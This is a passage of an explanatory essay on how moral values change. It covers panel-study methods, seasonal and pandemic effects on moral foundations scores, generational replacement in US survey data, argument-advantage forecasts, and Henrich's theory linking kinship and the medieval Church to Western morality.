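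Researchers usually test whether foundation scores or ideology comes first with a cross-lagged model, which uses people's earlier scores and earlier ideology to predict both their later scores and their later ideology. If earlier ideology improves the prediction of later scores, but earlier scores do little to improve the prediction of later ideology, this suggests that ideology has more influence.

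However, poor measurement can produce this result when neither has any influence. Suppose people's real foundation scores and real ideology never change, and have a correlation of 0.6. If the reliability of the foundation scores is 0.532 in the first survey and 0.706 in the second, and that of ideology is 0.9 in both, the model would give these coefficients:

- earlier ideology predicting later foundation scores, 0.27;
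- earlier foundation scores predicting later ideology, 0.05.

Ideology appears to be more than five times as influential because it helps predict the part of people's real foundation scores that the first survey missed. If reliability were 0.9 throughout, both coefficients would be 0.08. For this reason, the later study's better questionnaires matter a great deal, and the retest correlations in Rehren's reanalysis give some support to Hatemi and colleagues on this point.

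Even with perfect measurement, an ordinary cross-lagged model can make a permanent difference between people look like the influence of one trait on another. Suppose Maria is always more conservative than Tom and always scores higher on authority, perhaps because their parents raised them differently. The model could misread that difference as conservatism raising authority scores, or the reverse. A more recent version, the random-intercept model, compares each person with their own average. It would test whether Maria scores higher on authority than usual after a period when she was more conservative than usual.

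Two traits that go together across a population may not change together within one person. Danny Osborne and colleagues studied more than 17,000 people who had completed at least three surveys, according to PsyPost. Conservatives were less open to new experiences than liberals on average, and many researchers had assumed that openness shaped people's politics. But changes in a person's openness did not predict later changes in their conservatism, or the reverse. Nobody seems to have published a similar analysis of the moral foundations, so it is too early to conclude that ideology causes people's scores to change.

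If it does, average scores could move quickly for reasons that have little to do with moral upbringing. For example, a party whose supporters admire the police and the courts might turn against both institutions after its leader is prosecuted, and the supporters' authority scores could drop within months. This is consistent with Haidt's view. He wrote that many of the questionnaire's items measure judgements that people build on top of the foundations, and that a house can be remodelled without changing its foundation. But he doubted that small changes in the scores and in ideology should go together, because people hold on to political labels as social identities. A parent, for example, might come to value authority more without calling themselves more conservative.

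### The COVID-19 epidemic

Some researchers expect binding values to become stronger under threat, because group cohesion helps people survive danger. A survey of representative British samples before and after the 2005 London bombings found that liberals' endorsement of loyalty rose slightly and their endorsement of fairness fell. An epidemic should be a better test for purity, which supposedly arose to help people avoid disease.

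*The Advent of the COVID-19 Epidemic Did Not Affect Americans’ Endorsement* found no overall change in the scores of 237 people who had first answered in September 2019 or February 2020. The researchers expected the binding foundations to rise most among liberals and among people who felt most threatened, but neither group showed a consistent change. The upper end of the confidence interval for purity was a rise of about 0.1 points on the 0-to-5 scale.

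This rules out a large immediate effect, but not one that would matter to a historian, because long-term changes in moral weightings may also be small. If the SD of purity scores was about one point, a rise of 0.1 points would be 0.1 SD. By Zakharin and Bates's figures, a decade of cohort replacement could produce at most slightly more than that. Other studies that surveyed the same people before and during the epidemic found small changes in related attitudes. Support for strong authority and conformity rose by about 0.15 SD in Poland and 0.05 SD in the United Kingdom, and endorsement of gender stereotypes rose by about 0.1 SD in the United States. The two studies that tested whether these changes were connected with how threatened people felt found little or no connection, so the epidemic may not have caused them.

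The second survey also took place in the first two months of the epidemic. Long school closures, deaths in the family and arguments about vaccines came later, so a survey in April 2020 could not measure any effects they had.

### A cycle that repeats twice a year

Hohm and colleagues found that weekly average scores for the binding foundations followed a seasonal cycle, peaking around March and September and reaching their lowest points around June and December. The difference between the high and low points was about 0.2 SD, more than the change the epidemic study found in its first weeks. The researchers first noticed the pattern in data from 2017 and 2018, then predicted it for eight other years and found it in all but 2019. Care and fairness had no consistent cycle.

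The seasonal cycle explained about 14 per cent of the variation in the weekly averages, but less than 1 per cent of the variation between individuals. The seasonal rise is very small compared with the differences between people in how much they value authority. Averaging hundreds of answers cancels most of those differences, so the seasonal rise accounts for a larger share of the variation that remains.

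Different people answered each week, so the cycle might have come from changes in who visited the website. Hohm and colleagues tested this with 24,199 responses from August 2021 to August 2022 that included people's politics, religiosity, age, gender and income. The cycle was weak and not statistically significant in the raw averages, but it became stronger and significant after they adjusted for these characteristics, so a change in visitors is an unlikely explanation. This doesn't show that the same person scores higher in March than in June, and they recommend following individuals through the year to find out.

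The researchers suspected that anxiety might be responsible for the seasonal cycle, because Americans' reported anxiety and their Google searches for anxiety-related words followed a similar cycle. In their statistical models, however, reported anxiety accounted for only about 9 per cent of the seasonal effect and anxiety-related searches for about 21 per cent, so most of the cycle remains unexplained. Canada and Australia also had two peaks a year, while the United Kingdom had only a summer dip.

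Seasonal changes in scores probably did not hide an effect of the epidemic. The September survey took place near one seasonal peak, and the follow-up began in March, near the other. February falls about halfway between a low point and a peak, so people who first answered then should, if anything, have scored slightly higher in the spring even without an epidemic.

### How many people would a panel need?

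A large panel could help explain why older people score higher on the binding foundations. If ageing accounts for the whole gap that Zakharin and Bates found, and there is no period effect, the panel's average score on these foundations should rise by about 0.13 SD over ten years.

A high retest correlation makes a change in the average score easier to detect, although it does not show whether the average has changed. It helps because differences between individuals largely cancel out when researchers compare people with themselves. Measured in SDs of the original scores, the SD of the changes in people's scores is √(2 × (1 − retest correlation)). With a retest correlation of 0.6 over ten years, that SD is 0.89. A panel of about 370 people would then have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a rise of 0.13 SD in the average. Two separate surveys would need about 930 people each to have the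 same chance.

Shorter panels need many more people to detect the effect of ageing. Over three and a half years, the length of the panel that Rehren reanalysed, ageing would raise the average score by only about 0.05 SD. Detecting this would take about 2,300 people, even with a retest correlation of 0.7, but that panel had only 127.

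## Do societies change through new generations or changed minds?

The panels that repeat the Moral Foundations Questionnaire are too short and too small to show how a whole population changes over decades. The World Values Survey and the General Social Survey (GSS), which has questioned American adults since 1972, have run for much longer, and some of their questions can serve as proxies for the foundations. The American answers suggest that lasting changes in moral opinion come mostly from new generations replacing older ones, although people of all ages changed their minds about gay rights. It is harder to tell whether the weight given to each foundation also changed, or only opinions on particular issues.

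### Questions that can stand in for the foundations

| Foundation | Substitute question | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Authority | Is obedience an important quality for a child to learn? | It concerns children, and obedience competes with other qualities on a list |
| Purity | Are premarital, extramarital or same-sex relations wrong? How religious are you? | People also object to sex because of harm or broken promises |
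| Loyalty | How proud are you of your nationality? | It leaves out family, friends and other groups |

For the obedience question in the World Values Survey, people choose up to five qualities from a list, so a father who values obedience as much as ever will stop choosing it if five other qualities come to matter more to him. The question is therefore a reasonable measure of how much people value obedience relative to other qualities, but the result depends on which other qualities are on the list.

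Questions about sex overlap with half of the MFQ-2's purity statements. But a person can think premarital sex is wrong because it defies religious teaching, spreads disease or produces children without stable families. Better contraception could therefore reduce opposition even if people cared about purity as much as before.

National pride is probably the weakest substitute measure. It can fall because a government has started an unpopular war, and the citizens most ashamed of that war may be very loyal. Researchers can use questions about discrimination to measure fairness, but care has no obvious substitute measure.

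Pollsters have also asked for decades whether morals are in decline, but the answers reflect how people think others behave, not how much they themselves care about each moral value. A woman who thinks her neighbours have become less honest may value honesty as much as she always did. And if a whole society came to care less about purity, people might judge each other by the new standard and notice no decline.

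In a 2023 paper in *Nature*, Adam Mastroianni and Daniel Gilbert analysed 177 American survey results and found that the share of people reporting moral decline had not changed significantly over the years. *Bad to worse?* (2026), a post on the public opinion blog Just the Social Facts, objects that the analysis pooled more than 70 different questions. One was whether people had become less willing to help their neighbours over 25 years, and another was whether crime had increased in the last eight. If pollsters asked different questions in different decades, the differences between questions could hide a trend. Answers to one repeated question show a clear fall in satisfaction with the country's morals and ethics, while answers to another, about whether moral values are getting better or worse, show no clear trend. The objection is a good one, but even a perfect series would measure only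 people's opinion of their fellow citizens.

### Obedience since 1924

The longest comparison comes from Muncie, Indiana, studied by sociologists as "Middletown". Researchers asked parents there in 1924 which traits they most wanted in their children, and others repeated the questions in 1978. Alwin (1988), in *From Obedience to Autonomy*, compared the answers and found that parents had come to put less emphasis on obedience and conformity, and more on independence. Surveys in the Detroit area from 1958 onwards showed the same shift.

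Both Muncie surveys were of parents, so ageing is unlikely to explain much of the difference. But two surveys 54 years apart cannot show whether the change was steady, or whether it came from people changing their minds or from new generations of parents with different views.

This trend later slowed. *What Qualities Do Parents Value in Their Children?* (Lantagne, 2009) uses GSS data to show that the value American parents placed on autonomy stopped rising between 1986 and 2006, and that their move away from obedience slowed dramatically. The move away from obedience continued, at least among adults in general. *Temporal Changes in Individualism and Their Ramification in Japan* cites research in which the share of Americans ranking "to obey" as the most important thing for a child to learn was lower in 2008 than in 1986.

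The direction of change varies by country. In Australia, the share of people who named obedience as an important quality in children fell from 39 per cent in the country's first World Values Survey to 18 per cent in the most recent one. In Pakistan, it rose from 32 to 49 per cent.

### Splitting a change in two

Simple arithmetic can separate cohort replacement from change within cohorts. Imagine a town where every adult was born in either the 1920s or the 1950s.

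| | Share of adults, 1980 | Share of adults, 2015 | Think premarital sex is wrong, 1980 | Think premarital sex is wrong, 2015 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Born in the 1920s | 60% | 20% | 60% | 50% |
| Born in the 1950s | 40% | 80% | 30% | 25% |
| Whole town | 100% | 100% | 48% | 30% |

Opposition fell by 18 percentage points. To find how much of this came from cohort replacement, multiply the change in each cohort's share by its average level of opposition over the two years:

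(−0.4 × 55) + (0.4 × 27.5) = −11 points.

To find how much came from change within the cohorts, multiply each cohort's average share by the change in its opposition:

(0.4 × −10) + (0.6 × −5) = −7 points.

Replacement therefore accounts for 11 of the 18 points. The split depends slightly on the choice of averages. Using the 1980 levels of opposition for the first step and the 2015 shares for the second would give 12 and 6 instead of 11 and 7.

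The 7 points within cohorts could come from ageing or from a period effect. Ageing can also make replacement look more important than it is. If people grew stricter as they aged, and each generation followed the same path, the calculation would show a fall from replacement and an equal rise within cohorts, so the town's average would not move. Researchers therefore need to look at both parts before concluding that new generations are changing a society.

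### Which part is larger?

*America's Liberal Social Climate and Trends* (Hout, 2022) compared differences between birth cohorts with changes within them, using 283 variables from the General Social Survey from 1972 to 2018. The differences between cohorts were larger for 195 of the variables (69 per cent). The most recent cohorts gave more liberal answers than the earliest on 60 per cent of the variables and more conservative answers on 5 per cent. Within cohorts, 48 per cent of trends were liberal and 11 per cent conservative, so both kinds of change usually went in the same direction.

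*Sexual morality*, a 2026 analysis by the data scientist Allen Downey, estimated an effect for every birth year and every survey year in the GSS. The share of Americans who said premarital sex was always or almost always wrong fell from about 47 per cent in 1972 to about 20 per cent in 2024. Among people born in 1900 the figure was over 70 per cent, and among those born in the 2000s it was close to 10 per cent. The effect of survey year varied by only about 8 points, and it raised opposition between 1980 and 2000. The replacement of older generations by younger ones therefore explains most of the decline.

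Attitudes to medically assisted death are an even clearer case of change through generational replacement. Downey found that opposition to letting doctors end the life of an incurably ill patient who asks for it fell from more than 40 per cent in the earliest cohorts to 20 per cent among people born in 2006. Replacement accounts for the entire decline, because the period effect, the change shared by all cohorts, has generally raised opposition since 1990.

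Views on race relations followed a different pattern. In 1973, about 65 per cent of Americans preferred a law that let homeowners refuse to sell to someone because of race, and by 2024 fewer than 20 per cent did. Downey (2026), in *You Would Choose Now*, found almost no difference between cohorts born after 1960 but a fairly steady fall within cohorts over time, so evidently many people changed their minds.

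Neither Hout nor Downey estimated a separate effect of ageing. If people become stricter about sex as they grow older, Downey's estimates overstate the differences between generations and understate how much changing times made people more permissive.

Downey's four questions about sex are also a rough test of whether the weight people give purity has changed. Opposition to extramarital sex has barely moved in 50 years, while opposition to premarital and same-sex relations has fallen a lot. He suggests that objections based on immediate harm last longer than those based on religion and social norms. Adultery hurts a spouse and breaks a promise, so people can condemn it without caring about purity. The pattern fits a decline in purity's weight, but such a decline should have reduced opposition to premarital and same-sex relations at about the same time. Opposition to same-sex relations hardly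 changed between 1972 and 1990, so people must also have changed how they thought about particular issues.

### Same-sex relations

Opposition to same-sex relations fell by almost 50 percentage points in the 30 years after 1990. Cohort replacement alone could not have caused this. Assuming a steady trend and an unchanged mix of ages, opposition would have to be about 1.7 points lower with each later year of birth for replacement alone to produce the fall. People born 60 years apart would then differ by 100 points, with every 80-year-old opposed and every 20-year-old in favour.

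Downey found that same-sex relations had by far the largest period effect of his four questions. It is less certain that period change was larger than cohort change over the whole series. Hout measured how much adding survey year to birth cohort improved his predictions of people's answers (the period effect), and how much adding birth cohort to survey year improved them (the cohort effect). On his scale, where 0 means no improvement, the period effect was 0.15 and the cohort effect 0.20 for the morality of same-sex relations. Both were 0.23 for gay marriage.

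Squaring these figures gives the share of variation in people's answers that each effect explains on its own. For same-sex relations, that is about 2 per cent for period and 4 per cent for cohort. Together they explain about 14 per cent. More than half of that could be due to either effect, because later surveys also include later generations.

Period effects were clearly larger than cohort effects for some other subjects. Hout's figures for confidence in the leaders of Congress were 0.25 for period and 0.11 for cohort. For the view that taxes on the rich are too low, they were 0.21 and 0.11. Opinions like these respond to who is in office and what the government is doing.

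Change within cohorts can also reverse. In *Backlash of Homophobia?* (2023), Downey argued that acceptance of homosexuality was likely to keep growing, because only a very large and lasting period effect could outweigh generational replacement. In 2026 he found that opposition had risen slightly since 2020. The news site Zeale (2026) reports sharper reversals in a Gallup poll of 1,001 Americans. Between 2025 and 2026, the share who found it morally acceptable to have a baby outside marriage fell from 67 to 58 per cent, and acceptance of birth control fell from 90 to 83 per cent.

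Far too few adults die or come of age in one year for replacement to explain a nine-point drop. Two polls of this size could differ by about four points by chance, and the largest of 20 measured changes usually overstates the real change. Telling a lasting reversal from a one-year drop will take several more years of polling.

### Do adults keep updating their views?

In *Measuring Stability and Change in Personal Culture Using Panel Data*, Kiley and Vaisey (2020) tested this question using repeated interviews with the same people. The General Social Survey (GSS) interviewed three groups of adults between 2006 and 2014, each three times over four years. Kiley and Vaisey compared two accounts of how people answer. In the "settled dispositions" account, each adult has a lasting tendency and departs from it only temporarily. In the "active updating" account, people revise their views and keep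 the new ones until something else changes them.

Suppose Rosa rates her agreement with a statement as 2 in the first survey and 4 in the second. If her disposition is settled, both answers are equally good clues to it, and the best guess for her third answer is 3. If she has updated her view, the best guess is 4. Kiley and Vaisey estimated where the truth lay for each question with the formula

predicted third answer = α + β × [φ × second answer + (1 − φ) × first answer].

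Here φ is the relative weight of the more recent answer. It is 0.5 if dispositions are settled and moves closer to 1 the more people update their views. β measures how consistently people answer, and α is a constant.

They applied this to 183 survey measures and found no evidence of updating in 75 of them, about 40 per cent. Most of the other values of φ were between 0.5 and 0.6. The question of whether a woman should be able to get a legal abortion after rape had a higher φ than most, at 0.62. Of 2,259 people, 257 changed their answer between the first and second surveys. If every change were temporary, about 129 of them should have given the new answer again in the third survey. Since 147 did, only about 18 people, less than 1 per cent of the sample, appear to have changed their minds permanently.

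All six questions about gay rights showed updating. Kiley and Vaisey suggest that people reconsidered because the issue received enormous attention and political leaders changed their positions. Opinion on legalising marijuana also changed a lot in these years, but with little sign of updating, so they attribute that change mainly to cohort replacement. Questions about premarital sex and whether children should obey or think for themselves also showed some updating, without any comparable public debate. Becoming a parent might explain why people changed their views on obedience.

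Even if societies change through cohort replacement, people must form their views at some point. On 22 of the measures that showed updating, the amount varied consistently with age, and on most of these younger people updated more. On some questions, including whether people call themselves liberal or conservative, there was no evidence of updating after age 30.

In *How common is opinion change*, Vaisey (2023) used a panel with 17 surveys and reached a similar conclusion, that most but not all current cultural change comes through cohort replacement.

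The low rates in the GSS panels may matter more than they seem to. If 1 per cent of adults changed their minds for good every two years, all in the same direction, opinion would move by 5 points a decade, about as fast as opposition to premarital sex has fallen since 1972. In practice, people change in both directions, so their changes partly cancel out. The method can also miss some changes. Random errors in people's answers pull φ towards 0.5, and if everyone's answers shifted by the same amount, the shift would appear in the constant α rather than in φ.

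Most of these questions are about specific issues, and general values may change differently. *Individual and generational value change in an adult population* followed adults for 12 years and found change within generations. Universalism, a concern for the welfare of all people and of nature, became more important, especially among Millennials, who had the lowest scores. Universalism is close to care and fairness, so people's moral priorities may also keep changing after early adulthood.

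### Can opinions change while weightings stay the same?

Pontus Strimling and other researchers in Sweden have a theory of why moral opinion in the United States has become more liberal on many issues, and why it has changed faster on some than on others. *How does political discussion frequency impact political moral opinions?* (Eriksson, Vartanova and Strimling, 2022) sets out the theory's four assumptions.

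1. In daily life, people hear arguments for different moral opinions.
2. Liberals and conservatives both accept arguments about harm, violence, fairness and liberty. Arguments about loyalty, authority and purity matter mainly to conservatives.
3. People on both sides agree about which kinds of argument support which opinion.
4. People are more likely to change their minds when they hear a kind of argument that they accept.

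An opinion backed by strong care and fairness arguments can therefore win over anyone, while one that relies on purity or authority can win over mostly conservatives. Support for the first kind should grow slowly, starting with liberals and spreading to conservatives who talk to them.

The researchers measure an opinion's "argument advantage" by showing people a list of arguments and asking which ones support each side. Suppose a person says fairness and harm support "yes" on some issue and liberty supports "no". Two of the four generally accepted kinds of argument then favour "yes" and one favours "no", so the advantage of "yes" is 2/4 − 1/4 = 0.25. The researchers average these scores over about 100 people. Scores from liberals and conservatives correlated at 0.92, so people do not simply credit their own side with the better arguments.

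The original 2019 study covered 74 issues. In Stockholm University's *New scientific model can predict moral and political development*, Strimling explains that opinion on same-sex marriage moved fast because supporters appeal to fairness, while opponents appeal to authority and purity. Opinion on euthanasia moves slowly because both sides have powerful arguments. Later studies found the same relationship in other data. Argument advantage correlated at 0.61 with opinion change on 27 issues in the American National Election Studies, and *Cognitive ability and ideology join forces in the culture war* reports a correlation of 0.79 for 35 policies.

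In *Predicting how US public opinion on moral issues will change*, Strimling, Vartanova and Eriksson (2022) used the theory to make forecasts. Each year, the log odds of supporting an opinion (the logarithm of supporters divided by opponents) rise by about 0.24 times the opinion's argument advantage. An opinion with 40 per cent support and an advantage of 0.25 would reach 55 per cent in ten years. The table gives the typical error of three forecasting methods in percentage points, calculated as the square root of the average squared error.

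| Forecast | 2010 to 2018, 63 opinions | 2018 to 2021, 60 opinions |
|---|---|---|
| Argument advantage | 4.5 | 5.4 |
| Past trends continue | 5.3 | 5.4 |
| Nothing changes | 6.7 | 5.7 |

The second column is the harder test, because the researchers published their method and predictions before the data came out. The theory's predictions were slightly more accurate than a forecast of no change and as accurate as a forecast that continued past trends. The theory predicted the right direction of change for 68 per cent of opinions, against 60 per cent for past trends. When the researchers left out 14 questions connected with the George Floyd protests and the attack on the Capitol, the theory was more accurate than past trends, but they had not planned that comparison. The GSS also had to replace home interviews with a web survey because of the pandemic, and the response rate fell from 60 to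 17 per cent, so some of the apparent changes in opinion may reflect a change in who took part.

The forecast from 2010 to 2018 looks more impressive, but people rated the arguments years after 2010. By then, they had long heard supporters of gay marriage talk about equal rights. A winning side may also attract better arguments, so high scores could partly result from success.

Experiments address this problem more directly. In *Susceptibility to Moral Arguments Among Liberals and Conservatives*, Jansson and Strimling (2025) gave 375 people moral arguments on nine issues. According to the Institute for Futures Studies' *Built-in moral tilt in the public debate*, care and fairness arguments could move both liberals and conservatives, while more conservative arguments mostly persuaded conservatives. Eriksson and colleagues also found that liberals who discussed politics more often were more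 likely to hold the opinion with the argument advantage. There was little sign of this pattern among conservatives. But people who enjoy discussing politics may also differ in other ways.

If the theory is right, people can change their opinion on an issue without changing how much weight they give each moral concern. Suppose a voter always gives fairness a weight of 3 and purity a weight of 2. In 1985 she has heard only a purity argument against same-sex marriage, so she opposes it. By 2010 she has also heard that banning it denies couples equal rights, and because fairness matters more to her, she now supports it. A researcher who used her answers about same-sex marriage in place of the purity scale would record a large decline in purity, although she cares about it as much as before.

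The theory does not show that weightings have stayed the same. If Americans had gradually come to care less about purity, opinion would have moved in the same direction on the same issues. To separate the two explanations, researchers would need to ask people in different decades how much each kind of argument matters to them. The theory also does not explain sudden changes or reversals, such as those in the 2026 Gallup poll. Strimling and colleagues expect the effects of single events to fade over time, while the pressure from arguments continues.

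### Do countries move together?

Henri Santos, Michael Varnum and Igor Grossmann (2017) studied individualism in 78 countries over 51 years. They measured individualistic practices by household size, divorce and living alone, and values by the importance people gave to friends compared with family, to teaching children independence, and to self-expression as a national goal. The Association for Psychological Science's *Individualistic Practices and Values Increasing Around the World* reports that individualism has risen by about 12 per cent overall since 1960.

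Values became substantially more individualistic in 39 of the 53 countries with enough data, and less individualistic in Armenia, China, Croatia, Ukraine and Uruguay. Economic and social development was the best predictor of a rise, but China's values became less individualistic as the country grew richer. Measures of individualism overlap only partly with the moral foundations, since a person can live alone and still have a strong sense of duty to parents or country.

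Countries can grow further apart even when most of them move in the same direction. Across 76 countries in the World Values Survey, average answers became more spread out on 27 of 40 questions between 1981 and 2022. The spread increased by 141 per cent on whether homosexuality is justifiable, 61 per cent on euthanasia and 42 per cent on the importance of obedience in children. People in Europe, the Americas and Oceania became more permissive on the questions that diverged most, while the averages for Asia and Africa stayed about the same. Most of the divergence occurred in the earlier surveys, and it later levelled off.

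Canada and Hong Kong, for example, both had an income of about $25,000 per person in 2000 and about $50,000 by 2020. On a scale from 0 to 1, acceptance of homosexuality rose from 0.49 to 0.74 in Canada and from 0.29 to 0.44 in Hong Kong, so the gap between them grew from 0.20 to 0.30. Similar economic growth evidently does not produce the same moral change everywhere. Geography has become a better predictor of a country's values, because countries that are close together had more similar values in the latest surveys than in the earliest.

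## Did kinship and the medieval Church shape Western moral weightings?

Economic growth has not made countries' morals alike, so some of their differences probably have older causes. Joseph Henrich, a professor of human evolutionary biology at Harvard, traces many of them to the medieval Church. He argues that it broke up Europe's clans by banning cousin marriage, and that people who grew up outside clans became more individualistic and impartial. Fairly good evidence links close-knit kinship to a morality based on loyalty. The evidence that the Church loosened kinship in Europe is weaker, and nobody has measured how quickly morals changed as a result.

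### What is unusual about WEIRD morality?

A 2010 paper by Henrich and his colleagues drew attention to WEIRD populations and, according to Harvard Magazine's *Can the Catholic Church Help Explain Western Psychology?*, detailed how they differ from the rest of the world. One difference is whether they apply the same rules to friends and strangers. Researchers have tested this by asking whether someone should lie in court to help a friend whose reckless driving killed a pedestrian. People in WEIRD countries are less likely to approve of the lie.

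Muthukrishna, Henrich and Slingerland (2020), in *Psychology as a Historical Science*, note that societies also differ in whether intentions matter to moral judgement. For instance, people in one society may excuse a traveller who takes someone else's bag by mistake, while people in another may treat him much like a thief. The table compares the main WEIRD traits with the moral foundations.

| WEIRD trait | Closest match | Where the fit is loose |
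|---|---|---|
| Same rules for friends and strangers | High fairness relative to loyalty | Someone can value fairness highly but only among friends |
| Trust in strangers | None | It is a belief about how people behave, not about right and wrong |
| Attention to intent | None | Intent can matter for an offence against any foundation |
| Weaker obligations to relatives | Low loyalty | Loyalty also covers countries, teams and other groups |
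| Less obedience and conformity | Low authority | Copying one's friends is not the same as deferring to rank |

If Henrich is right, WEIRD populations should give loyalty and authority less weight relative to fairness. None of the traits in his theory corresponds closely to care or purity, so it predicts less about those two.

### From cousin marriage to guilds

Henrich set out his account in a 2020 book, *The WEIRDest People in the World*. He and three colleagues had tested much of it the year before in *The Church, intensive kinship, and global psychological variation* (Schulz, Bahrami-Rad et al.). They argue that after farming began, about 12,000 years ago, many societies developed intensive kinship, with clans, cousin marriage and several generations living together. People in such societies depend on relatives for work and protection, so children learn to conform, obey their elders and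 be loyal to the group.

The Church gradually undermined these arrangements in Western Europe. Passmore and Watts, in *WEIRD People and The Western Church*, give examples from Henrich's book. In 305 a council at Elvira banned widowers from marrying their late wife's sister. Pope Gregory I prohibited first-cousin marriage in a letter of 600, and a ban issued at Douci in 874 covered third cousins. Early in the second millennium the Church extended the ban to sixth cousins. It also opposed polygamy, arranged marriage and legal adoption, and often required newly married couples to set up their own household. Many family lines died out because they had no legitimate heir.

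A ban on marrying sixth cousins is very restrictive. Suppose every couple has two children who survive and have two children of their own, and no relatives have married each other. A person then has 4 first cousins and 16 second cousins, and the number quadruples with each further degree, reaching 4,096 sixth cousins. In a village of 300 people, almost everyone could be a forbidden relative, so anyone who obeyed the rule would have to look for a spouse elsewhere.

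People without a clan needed other sources of work and protection. According to Atari and Henrich's *Historical Psychology* (2023), Europeans then formed voluntary associations, such as guilds, universities and charter towns, and increasingly traded with people they did not know. A reputation for treating strangers fairly became more useful, and loyalty to cousins less so.

| Step | Approximate date |
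|---|---|
| The Church bans marriages between relatives | From 305, more often in the seventh and eighth centuries |
| Small, independent households become normal in much of Europe | By 1500, and centuries earlier in some regions |
| Voluntary associations and impersonal markets spread | High Middle Ages, roughly 1000 to 1300 |
| People become more individualistic and impartial | Gradually, with no direct measurements before the twentieth century |

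The second and third steps overlap, and the dates are too broad to show that families changed first in the places where guilds and markets later grew. In *Cognitive bugs, alternative models, and new data*, a reply to critics of the book, Henrich (2022) adds that markets and towns in turn weakened kinship further.

### Measuring the Church and the family

Schulz and colleagues measured a country's Church exposure as the number of centuries before 1500 that its population's ancestors spent under the Western (later Roman Catholic) or Eastern (later Orthodox) Church. They adjusted for migration after 1500, so the United States counts as having long exposure because of its European settlers.

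They divided the map of 440 European regions into rectangles of about 14 by 7 kilometres. For every half-century from 550 to 1500, they checked whether each rectangle was within 100 kilometres of an active bishopric (the seat of a bishop). A region's exposure is the average of these checks. If half of a region was near a bishopric from 1000 onwards and the other half never was, its exposure would be about a quarter of the maximum.

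The study measured kinship with an index based on the Ethnographic Atlas, a record of the customs of 1,291 preindustrial societies. The index averages five features: a preference for cousin marriage, polygyny, extended families that live together, descent through only one parent's line, and clans or communities that keep to themselves. The study also collected twentieth-century rates of cousin marriage. The rates for Italy, Spain and France came from requests to the Pope for permission to marry a cousin.

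The study had 24 outcomes, from survey answers and laboratory games to blood donations and the unpaid parking tickets of United Nations diplomats in New York. None is a moral foundations score. The closest are questions about obedience and tradition, and the story of the reckless driver.

### Countries, regions and the children of immigrants

| Comparison | Extra time under the Western Church | Difference in outcomes |
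|---|---|---|
| Between countries | 500 years | 0.80 to 1.15 SD on four measures |
| Between regions of the same European country | 1,000 years | About 0.1 SD |
| Between children of immigrants in the same European country | 1,000 years, in the mother's country of origin | 0.16 to 0.29 SD |

The first row is less impressive than it looks because it uses the spread between country averages, while the other two use the spread between individuals, which is usually much wider.

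Across countries, Church exposure had a correlation of 0.63 with a scale combining 17 of the outcomes, and −0.69 with approval of lying for the reckless driver. Obedience, the outcome closest to the authority foundation, is a problem for the theory. People in countries with a longer Church history were less likely to call obedience an important quality in children (a correlation of −0.41), but this relationship disappeared when Schulz and colleagues adjusted for four features of geography, such as latitude and the suitability of land for farming. But with the same adjustments, the share of people who valued obedience was about 3 percentage points higher in countries one standard deviation higher on the kinship index.

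Comparing regions within a country removes differences in national wealth, law and government. In these comparisons, the largest difference was in conformity and obedience, which were 0.15 SD lower for each extra 1,000 years a region had spent under the Western Church. The pattern also held in formerly socialist countries and after adjusting for people's religiosity.

Across 92 Italian provinces, people donated about 8 fewer bags of blood per 1,000 inhabitants where cousin marriage was twice as common. The average was 28 bags. Donors were unpaid and did not know who would receive their blood, so their behaviour is good evidence about generosity to strangers. The difference remained after adjusting for the old border between north and south.

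Comparing immigrants' children gives the best evidence that families pass these traits on. Two women who grew up in Germany, for example, went to similar schools and live under the same laws, though one's mother may have come from Spain and the other's from Pakistan. The kinship index predicted differences even among people whose mothers came from countries with less than 120 years under the Western Church, although those estimates were less precise. So the link between kinship and individualism is not just a contrast between Europe and everywhere else.

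However, one result in the same data does not fit the theory. On three of the four measures, each century under the Eastern Church was associated with a larger difference than a century under the Western Church. For conformity and obedience, the difference was 0.053 SD per century under the Eastern Church and 0.029 SD under the Western Church. The Eastern Church never adopted the broad bans on cousin marriage and did little to enforce the rules it had, so its effect should have been much weaker, as it was in the comparison between countries. The gap between the two Churches could be due to chance, or something other than the bans could be responsible for the differences.

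### Tight kinship and loyalty

The economist Benjamin Enke tested the link with kinship using moral foundations scores. His paper *Kinship, Cooperation, and the Evolution of Moral Systems* (2017, final version 2019) uses a similar index based on six features of kinship, also from the Ethnographic Atlas. The index runs from 0 for the loosest systems to 1 for the tightest.

Enke used answers to the original Moral Foundations Questionnaire from 285,792 visitors to YourMorals.org. Besides the loyalty score, he calculated how much people valued loyalty and authority relative to care and fairness. He called care and fairness "universal" values, and loyalty and authority "communal" or "tribalistic" ones because they depend on a person's relationship with others. Including purity among the communal values did not change the results.

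| Comparison | Difference in loyalty | Difference in communal relative to universal values |
|---|---|---|
| Between countries | 0.84 SD | 1.09 SD |
| Between people from different countries of birth who live in the same country | 0.45 SD | 0.35 SD |

The figures compare the tightest possible kinship with the loosest, after adjusting for geography, historical ways of life and other characteristics. Most real comparisons would give smaller differences. Two countries with scores of 0.75 and 0.25, for instance, would differ by half as much.

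The second row, which includes 26,657 immigrants, is the more convincing of the two because these people answered the questionnaire while living in the same society as the locals they are compared with. But immigrants differ from those who stay at home, and visitors to a website about morality are not typical of any country. Later researchers also found comparability problems with the original questionnaire. Enke's other evidence helps because it does not depend on the questionnaire. Among 82 historical societies, those with tighter kinship were also more loyal to their local community, according to codes based on anthropologists' records.

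Enke found that people in societies with tight kinship trusted their neighbours more, but foreigners and followers of other religions less. They also attached more importance to helping the people around them. These differences do not make them less moral overall. Jonathan Beauchamp, who worked on the study of the Church, similarly says in *Mapping the end of incest and dawn of individualism* (2019), a Harvard news release, that weaker kinship is not better, and gives the example of close families that support their members financially.

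Enke argues that kinship and moral values developed together, not that one produced the other. A society that already valued loyalty might have been more likely to keep its clans.

### Were European families already small?

Henrich's theory requires that Europeans had intensive kinship before the Church intervened. In the Harvard Gazette's *Roman Catholic Church ban in the Middle Ages loosened family ties* (2019), Schulz says there is good evidence that Europe's kinship structure was once much like that of other regions. Passmore and Watts are less sure, citing research suggesting that monogamy was common from at least the Neolithic, thousands of years before Christianity, and that Roman aristocrats rarely married the children of their father's brother or mother's sister. If so, the Church may have written down changes that were already under way. They also point out that surviving Roman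 records mostly describe rich and powerful men.

Henrich replies that the evidence for early monogamy comes from an unreliable method. Researchers took the marriage customs of societies around 1900 and worked backwards along a family tree of languages to estimate their ancestors' customs. When another researcher applied the method to religion, it placed Christianity thousands of years before Jesus. The method fails when customs spread between neighbouring peoples, as Christian marriage did. Ancient DNA also suggests that many early farming communities in Europe practised polygyny and traced descent through men.

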